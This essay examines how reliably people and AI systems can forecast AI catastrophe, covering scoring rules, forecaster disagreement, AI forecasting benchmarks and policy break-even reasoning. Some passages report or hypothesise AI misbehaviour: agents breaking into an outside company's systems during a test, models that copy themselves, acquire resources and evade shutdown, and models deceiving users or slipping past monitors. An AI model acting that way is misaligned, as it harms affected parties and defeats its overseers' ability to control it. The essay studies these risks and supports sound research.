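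The shutdown criterion shows how hard it is to write a rule in advance. It applies to systems that cost at least $10 million to develop, and it lists autonomous hacking by an AI as power-seeking behaviour. The agents arguably did not act autonomously, since OpenAI had told them to hack something. OpenAI acted to contain the agents, which counts as disabling the system if "system" means the running agents, but not if it means the underlying model.

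The median participant who was worried about AI gave this event a 30% chance by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 5%. If a judge rules that it has happened, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.90, and the worried participant looks much better. If the judge rules that it hasn't, and nothing similar happens by 2030, the scores are 0.09 and 0.0025, and the sceptic looks better.

Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem. Someone who expects dangerous AI may read a question about AI resisting shutdown and picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture an event that meets the criteria only on a technicality. They can then appear to disagree about what the event would prove when they are imagining different events.

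More careful wording would have solved only part of this problem. If a question excluded anything that happens during a test, it would still be unclear whether the break-in counted, because it began in a test but affected a real company outside it. Forecasters would also have to agree on whose intentions count and who decides. It is safer to forecast several narrower events, such as unauthorised access to an outside company's systems, and to leave the word "misalignment" out of the criteria.

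### Does short-term accuracy show whom to believe?

Nobody can yet score the catastrophe forecasts themselves, so one alternative is to trust people who forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament partly tested this idea. Its median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

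Once 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on them with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate, so accuracy on these questions is no reason to prefer either group's view of catastrophe.

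Forecasting skill may still correlate with risk estimates. A score based on 38 questions, many of them related, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls the observed correlation towards zero. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in people's scores. Researchers should then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the threshold for statistical significance, so they could easily miss it.

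Short-term questions also do little to show whether the people most or least worried about AI are right if both groups give the same answers. According to the tournament's full report, as quoted by a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, these two groups of participants agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-range indicators. Two people who both predict a benchmark score of 80% will be equally accurate on that question, even if one puts the risk of extinction a hundred times higher than the other.

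Participants who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. That suggests their estimates reflect a general outlook on danger, since an argument specific to AI would not raise their estimates for nuclear war. Another commenter noted that several of the best performers in a different contest saw more risk from AI than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters belonged to overlapping communities.

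Once the tournament's 2030 questions have answers, the institute can check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about catastrophe. This would be a better test, but it would still work only if someone who can predict the cost of hydrogen or a benchmark score can also judge an event with no precedent.

### What would change the two camps' minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues tried a more direct approach in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that could settle their dispute. The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that could be confirmed only after a million years, because the population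 had to stay below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least that long.

Over eight weeks, the median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave the response of policymakers and the public to AI as the reason.

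Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. They disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it ever would. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The worried group put most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics put most of it later. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

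The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's estimates, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table gives five of these questions that resolve by 2030, with each group's median answer, the worried group's first.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
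| An evaluator such as METR concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.1% |
| The computing power needed for a top score in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 0.3% | 23.1%, 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.2% | 17.8%, 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | 32.4%, 0.1% |
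| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100 | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 16.7%, 0.02% |

Of these, the evaluator's conclusion was the best for bringing the camps together, but the Forecasting Research Institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Nearly everyone agreed that the conclusion would be bad news, though a few worried participants said they would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

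One typical pair shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic (alias Blake) put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a worried participant (alias Yael) put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If an evaluator finds the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.

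Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2% using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 percentage points

This gap is one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, which is the original gap reduced by 5.35%. They calculated that percentage with a logarithmic measure of disagreement instead of subtracting one forecast from the other.

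Nearly all of the convergence occurs because Yael's probability for the finding is higher than the combined probability. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, the two possible new estimates average 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, which is Yael's original estimate. Since consistent forecasters can't predict the direction of their own next revision, two people can expect to converge only if at least one of them is likely to be surprised.

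The sceptics also can't consistently think they are likely to raise their low estimates by a large factor. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The sceptics and the worried group each expected to learn most from people like themselves. The most informative 2030 event for the sceptics was a change of mind among superforecasters, and for the worried group it was a change of mind among alignment researchers. The median sceptic would not update at all if the researchers changed their minds. Such changes may reflect new evidence, but predicting them does not identify what that evidence would be.

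### Where the indicators stand in October 2026

The evaluator question still seems to be open. AI systems have become much better at some of the component skills. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%, and METR has since measured much longer tasks. But the criterion requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation, and skill at software alone doesn't meet it.

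There is also no sign of a 100-fold efficiency gain within a month. Even if better algorithms triple the productivity of computing power every year, a 100-fold gain takes just over four years. Both camps tended to see a gain within a month as a sign that AI had become able to improve itself.

The Hugging Face break-in may already mean that the answer to the shutdown question is yes. If so, the median answers imply that the worried group's estimate should now be about 30% and the sceptics' 0.2%. The sceptics' estimate would have risen by two thirds, but the gap between the groups would be wider than at the end of the study. The two questions about changes of mind will need new surveys.

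A participant may also interpret an event differently when it happens than they expected to. The study included two versions of a question about "warning shots", in which AI causes one disaster and then a larger one within three years. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, the worried group's median risk was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. With about an hour, the medians were 17% and 23%. The disasters now lowered the group's estimate instead of raising it, perhaps because people had thought more about how governments would respond. With only 11 people in the group, a few changes of mind could have caused the reversal.

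### What would a quiet 2030 prove?

If no catastrophe happens by 2030, people who gave it a low probability will feel that events have proved them right. The evidence for this would be extremely weak. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.08%, which are the LEAP experts' medians for rapid and slow progress. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the two forecasts made what actually happened. If nothing happens, it is

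(1 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.0008) = 0.99

Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now give the more worried one a 49.8% chance of being right. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher forecast by 12.5 to 1. If the risk stayed the same in every four-year period, it would take about 320 periods without a catastrophe, or almost 1,300 years, to produce odds of 20 to 1 against the 1% forecast.

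Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would hardly narrow even the gap between the worried group's 20% estimate of the risk by 2100 and the sceptics' 0.12%. If the annual risk is constant from 2023 onwards, these figures imply about a 2% and a 0.01% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The absence of a catastrophe by then would be 0.98 times as likely under the worried group's forecast as under the sceptics'. A member of the worried group who updated consistently would lower their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 20% to about 18%, or by less if they expect most of the danger to come later, from more capable systems.

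Researchers usually remedy weak evidence by asking more questions, but testing small probabilities requires a great many. If n independent events each have a 1% chance, the probability that none happens is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. A researcher therefore needs about 300 independent questions without a single event to rule out a rate of 1% at the usual 5% threshold. Ruling out a rate of 0.08% would take more than 3,700.

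More questions are needed in practice because forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together. If ten related questions provide as much information as three independent ones, the researcher needs about 1,000 to rule out 1%. Whether an AI catastrophe happens by 2030 can also be observed only once, so most of the questions would have to be about other rare events. A perfect record on rare coups and earthquakes would usefully show that a forecaster's "1%" usually means 1%, but not that the forecaster understands AI.

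### What earlier indicators can and cannot repair

Events that may happen before a catastrophe can provide much better evidence, especially if the two sides give them very different probabilities. The worried group gave a 25% chance that an evaluator would find the three dangerous abilities by 2030, and the sceptics gave 1%. If an evaluator does find them, the likelihood ratio is 25 in the worried group's favour. An observer who began with a 50% chance that the worried group had the better view of these abilities should raise it to 96%. If no evaluator finds them by then, the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.99, or 0.76, and the observer should lower the 50% to 43%. Either result is far more informative than the absence of a catastrophe.

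But such a result would test only what the groups believe about AI's abilities. Even if an evaluator found those abilities, the worried group would still put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 1%. They disagree about what happens next, including whether AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill people and whether society would stop them in time. Trusting the worried group's 25% because it was right about the abilities assumes that skill at one kind of forecast carries over to the other, and the 2022 tournament found no evidence that it does.

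Counting smaller accidents and extending the trend does not bridge this gap either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal tries this with terrorism, where researchers have data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Attacks become rarer as the death toll rises, following a power law, and extending that trend to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the result seriously. The death tolls in the data span about three orders of magnitude (a thousandfold range), and the extrapolation adds seven more.

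Small errors become enormous when a trend is extrapolated this far. The exponent that sets the steepness of the line varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. If two lines with those exponents meet at the largest attacks on record, their estimates for an attack seven orders of magnitude larger differ by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion. Deaths caused by AI are much rarer than deaths from terrorism, so a trend fitted to them would be even less certain. Those deaths would also come from current systems, while people who fear extinction mostly worry about systems that don't exist yet.

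Data can still settle part of a forecast. In titotal's example, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth but have no comparable record of attempts to deflect them. With AI, researchers can measure how often models deceive users in a test, or how often monitors catch them. They can also observe how companies and governments respond to incidents, which bears directly on the sceptics' belief that society would react well to early signs of danger. An estimate built from several stages is more trustworthy when some of them rest on such data, but the untested stages can still make the total wrong by a large factor.

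An indicator also helps only if people agree on what it means. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close, so nearly everyone could cite it as support for their own view.

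Forecasters can prevent some of this by writing down in advance how much each result would change their estimate. The median sceptic said in 2023 that the evaluator's finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If the evaluator does report that finding and the sceptic's estimate stays at 0.1%, critics can reasonably ask what has changed since 2023, though they still won't know whether 1% was right.

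## Do training, aggregation or AI forecasters improve such estimates?

In experiments, people estimated probabilities more accurately after less than an hour of training, and researchers improved the estimates further by correcting inconsistent answers and averaging the results. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. None of this evidence comes from forecasts of scenarios four years ahead.

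### Training and selection

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The project randomly assigned volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught volunteers to look for comparison classes (groups of similar past cases), average estimates from several sources and beware of overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100%.

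Scenario training and probability training both improved accuracy in the first year. Probability training helped more, but the differences were small. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question had an average Brier score of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment through all four years. Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones every year, by 10% to 11% in the first, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the first year, the average score was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with it, where lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, that is like raising the probability given to every correct answer from 54% to 56%. This is a small improvement, though a good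 one for an hour's training.

The evidence that probability training works better than scenario training is weaker. Chang and colleagues, who used a smaller sample from the same first year, found no difference between the two. The project then merged the courses, so it never tested scenario training alone again.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters also labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts. Those who cited comparison classes were more accurate on average, while political reasoning, such as considering the interests of powerful people, had no clear link with accuracy. This may partly be because questions with good comparison classes are easier. Either way, estimates of the chance of losing control of AI are likely to be less accurate, because no comparison class exists.

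Selecting good forecasters had a much larger effect than training. After the first year, the project put its best 60 forecasters, the top 2%, into five teams. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
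| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters' lead comes from both their talent and working with other talented people. Mellers and colleagues can't separate the two effects because they didn't have any equally good forecasters work alone.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the forecast is, which matters for forecasts about 2030. The tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. Even over such short periods, the superforecasters' error was more than three times as large in the first week as in the last. The "four years" of the experiment were four separate tournaments, each lasting less than a year, so they didn't test forecasts four years ahead.

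A later study by Mellers and others, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Even at the end of 2026, a forecast for the end of 2030 has to cover almost 1,500 days.

### Correcting and averaging

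Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested a correction that needs no training. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle about a detained man who belonged to one of four invented tribes. The puzzle included each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. The correct probabilities for the four tribes were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming the facts were independent of one another within each tribe.

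Half of the analysts had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a widely taught technique in which analysts rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. They were slightly less accurate than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The technique helped them judge which facts were informative, but this did not improve their probabilities.

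Both groups gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 154% without the technique and 177% with it, as support theory predicts when people judge several possibilities one at a time. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. Answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the mean absolute error, the average distance between the stated and correct probabilities, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total improvement of 61%. Groups of three were enough to get most of the benefit of averaging.

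The 61% reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by about as much, simply by pulling extreme numbers towards the middle. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of 0.135, which is better than the typical analyst managed after correction. Copying the tribes' shares of the population from the instructions would have produced an error of 0.095, almost as good as the average of all 50 analysts' answers. Averaging did bring out some knowledge, since larger groups of analysts ranked the four tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random answers did not.

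A similar gain is unlikely in most surveys about AI scenarios. If respondents have to divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress, their probabilities already add up and don't need correcting. Correction could still help when people estimate scenarios separately or give conditional forecasts that contradict their overall ones. But Mandel and colleagues' puzzle had a correct answer they could calculate, and a person who knows nothing about AI can give perfectly consistent weights.

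Better evidence supports averaging many people's forecasts of real events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

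### How ForecastBench and FutureEval score AI

Two ongoing tests compare AI forecasters with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. One, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, automatically generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Dataset questions favour a forecaster who can quickly look up a lot of data, while market questions more often need judgement about one-off events.

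ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. It also has to adjust for the difficulty of the questions, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and today's AI systems answer different questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical estimate of how the superforecasters would have done on the new questions.

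Metaculus launched the other test, FutureEval, in February 2026 as an extension of its earlier tournaments for AI forecasters (Metaculus, 2026). One part gives the major AI models the same prompt and ranks them. In another, developers enter bots that can use several models and their own search tools. A team of the ten best bots then competes with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

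The score for each yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the actual outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of zero means a tie. Because the score is logarithmic, confident mistakes lower it sharply. If the bots gave 1% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 10%, the bots would lose 230 points on that question. Over 99 questions, the number in the spring comparison, this one mistake would lower their average by 2.3 points.

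### The latest standings

The professionals' lead in FutureEval has almost disappeared. The table gives the scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) and illustrates what they mean.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' typical probability for an outcome that the professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
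| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer results, published in December 2026, are consistent with either team being somewhat better, because their p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Human professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

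A team of all 274 bots did worse than a team of the best ten, scoring −12.08 compared with −0.26. The spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), also found that performance declined once a team grew beyond about ten bots. Averaging works best when every member is reasonably good, which is also a reason to be careful with large surveys that anyone can join.

On ForecastBench, people clearly led at first. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that expert forecasters significantly outperformed the best language model. On an early ForecastBench leaderboard (2025), the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the public's had 0.121. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) still ranked superforecasters first, with a difficulty-adjusted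 score of 0.081.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system the institute knew of to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute said the results fit parity better than clear AI superiority, and that comparisons with the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

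Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, had raised this and other objections before the July results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that because new AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. It also reports that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI on market questions. It prints the scores as 0.40 and 0.59, but these must be 0.040 and 0.059, because always answering 50% would score 0.25.

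That lead on market questions is now out of date. The company has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but its objection to the 2024 baseline is sound, and the institute agrees with it. FutureEval avoids the problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time, and it also shows a near tie. The ForecastBench result is therefore much harder to dismiss as a product of its method.

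The speed of the change also surprised forecasters. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. The first AI systems matched the baseline five months after the survey's publication, but they have not yet beaten it.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The cup is open to anyone, and finishing first among hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill, so several AIs near the top are stronger evidence than a single winner. Two weeks earlier, de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, which makes one of those agents, but a year before he had written that language models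 could not compete with the best human forecasters. The next cup runs until 1 January 2027.

### When the answers leak

Developers often test AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved, because they can get thousands of results in a day instead of waiting months. People who remember how an election ended can't be tested this way, but developers can use a model whose training data stop before the election and give it only older news articles. This method is good for comparing two versions of a system, but it has a serious weakness as evidence that AI beats people, because the model can still be exposed to the answer.

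A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training if its developer misjudged when the training data end. A search tool may also return an article that was published before the outcome was known but updated afterward. Even an article about something else can reveal an election result by mentioning who is president. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, because it can't reliably reason as if it had never learned the answer.

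When an AI system is tested on old questions, a small amount of leaked information about the outcomes can make it look better than human forecasters. In one test on old ForecastBench questions, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' median of 0.111. Leaks would explain the whole difference if they gave the system a perfect score on only 2.7% of the questions, assuming those questions were otherwise of average difficulty. The developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, but a system may run many searches for each question, so the share of questions affected could be higher.

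Leaks are especially hard to avoid in tests of long-range forecasts. A fair test of what a model in 2022 would have predicted for 2026 needs a model that has learned nothing since 2022. Models from that time are far weaker than today's, so their results would be weak evidence of how well today's models forecast. Training a stronger model only on material written before 2022 would be a useful but expensive experiment.

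### Would an AI give consistent scenario weights?

A good record on separate questions does not guarantee that a model's probabilities for several scenarios fit together. According to de Neufville, AI agents now understand the simpler rule that probabilities add up to 100%. But conditional forecasts seem to be a particular weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the post, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Estimates of AI risk depend on conditional forecasts because they usually combine the weight of each scenario with the chance of a catastrophe if it happens.

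Anyone who plans to use a model's scenario weights can check them for consistency first, and the check is easier than with people. A person who has just given rapid progress a 20% chance will remember this when the question returns in different words. A model can answer each version in a new conversation, with no memory of the others. The tester can ask:

- for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress in three separate conversations, to see whether they add up to 100%
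- for the same scenario on lists of three and five options, to see whether its weight drifts towards an equal share
- for a small risk as a percentage and as "1 in X"
- for the overall chance of a catastrophe and for its chance in each scenario, to see whether the parts give the same total.

Suppose a model gives the three scenarios 35%, 50% and 30%, which add up to 115%. The tester can correct the total by subtracting five percentage points from each, as in the experiment with the analysts. The size of the correction also shows how much the model's answers depend on how the tester asks. Repeating each question several times would show how much of this variation is random, and averaging the answers would reduce the random part.

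### From a few weeks to 2030

Even a perfectly consistent model would be untested on four-year forecasts. The spring FutureEval questions covered things like Tesla's quarterly car deliveries, and all resolved within about five months. On such questions, a forecaster can do well by finding the latest figures, extending a trend and assuming that little will change. The standard prompt that Wilson describes includes a statement that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. One of the main disagreements among people who weight scenarios for 2030 is whether AI will make the world change faster.

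Matching superforecasters also does not make an AI better than them, and they badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no connection with their views on long-term risk, and the same may be true of AI forecasters. A model could learn to predict next month's benchmark scores much better than any person and still be no better than people at judging whether a system more capable than itself will follow its developers' intentions.

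Agreement between several AI models would be weak evidence for the probabilities they assign, because the models are trained on much of the same text, including the published forecasts and scenarios that a reader might want to check. If five models all give rapid progress a probability of about 20%, all five estimates may come from the same survey.

Existing benchmarks will be slow to show whether AI forecasters improve such estimates. ForecastBench began in 2024, so no four-year forecast on it can resolve before 2028. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores a model's forecast against the crowd's current one. A model that answered a market question about 2030 today would therefore be rewarded for most of the next four years for agreeing with the crowd, even where the crowd was wrong.

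## How should scenario probabilities enter decisions about AI safety?

No forecaster has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes years ahead, but governments and companies must decide about safety measures anyway. They rarely need an exact probability for this. Often they only need to know whether the risk is above the level that would justify a measure.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a safety measure costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a catastrophe, which would cause a loss of L. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost if

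p > C ÷ (r × L)

With C = 1, L = 1,000 and r = 0.2, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. The median LEAP expert's estimate for 2030 is below this under slow progress (0.08%) and above it under rapid progress (1%). The measure costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.16 under slow progress and 2 under rapid progress.

The decision therefore depends on how likely rapid progress is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall risk would reach 0.5% when rapid progress had a 46% chance. Two advisers who put that chance at 20% and 35% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should reject the measure. If they put it at 35% and 60%, they do need to resolve it, because only the first should reject the measure.

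For other measures the whole range from 0.08% to 1% leads to the same decision, as these invented examples show.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.08%? | Worth it at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testing of models | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5% | No | Yes |
| Long halt to development | 5 | 0.4 | 1.25% | No | No |

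A measure may also have benefits that don't depend on a catastrophe. For example, better computer security at an AI company also protects it from ordinary thieves. If these benefits are worth B, the break-even probability falls to (C − B) ÷ (r × L). When B is at least as large as C, the measure is worth having even if the risk of catastrophe is zero.

r is just as uncertain as p, though people argue mostly about p. If outside testing removed 5% of the risk instead of 20%, its break-even probability would rise from 0.5% to 2%, and if it removed half, the figure would fall to 0.2%. A measure that made a catastrophe more likely would have a negative r, and no value of p could justify it on safety grounds.

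The formula also fails if L is unlimited, as it might be for someone who counts every person who could ever live. The break-even probability is then zero, so any measure with any chance of helping seems justified, however much it costs. Two opposite measures could both pass this test if each had a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They don't object to companies using such estimates or researchers making them, but they say a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. If it stops developers from releasing AI models openly, for example, it harms everyone who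 would have benefited from those models.

A forecaster could justify a probability by comparing the event with similar past cases. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. No one has a tested theory for calculating the probability either, whereas astronomers have one for asteroid impacts.

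Scenario probabilities rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show which forecasters to trust, partly because ordinary scores hardly penalise overestimating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

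These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the comparison answer different questions, and on 99% of the questions both would give the true probability. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 1%, roughly 800 questions would be enough. Nobody has 800 comparable questions about AI disasters, so exaggerated fears still can't be detected in practice, although they could be in principle.

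Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That view is defensible, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. The superforecasters, whose estimates they would trust over those of AI experts, badly underestimated AI progress in the same tournament.

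Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation is harder to defend than their criticism. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But rejecting the outside testing in the example makes sense only if the risk is below 0.5%, or if testing would remove less of it than expected. They say restricting development would probably increase the risk, which would make r negative, but that claim has no reference class or tested theory behind it either. One reader commented that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

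A Metaculus employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast. Readers can't tell what probability the word stands for, and nobody can hold the writer to it later. Numbers let people compare how the same event would change their minds. In the reply's example, someone puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand.

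Those figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of later believing the risk is 1 in 1,000 implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 today, ten times the stated estimate. The mistake supports the reply, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk negligible.

The reply is less convincing about accountability. It suggests that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss the dangers, but in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. It also cites Metaculus' estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. That forecast was useful when commentators contradicted one another, but wars have many precedents, and the forecasters learned the answer within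 weeks.

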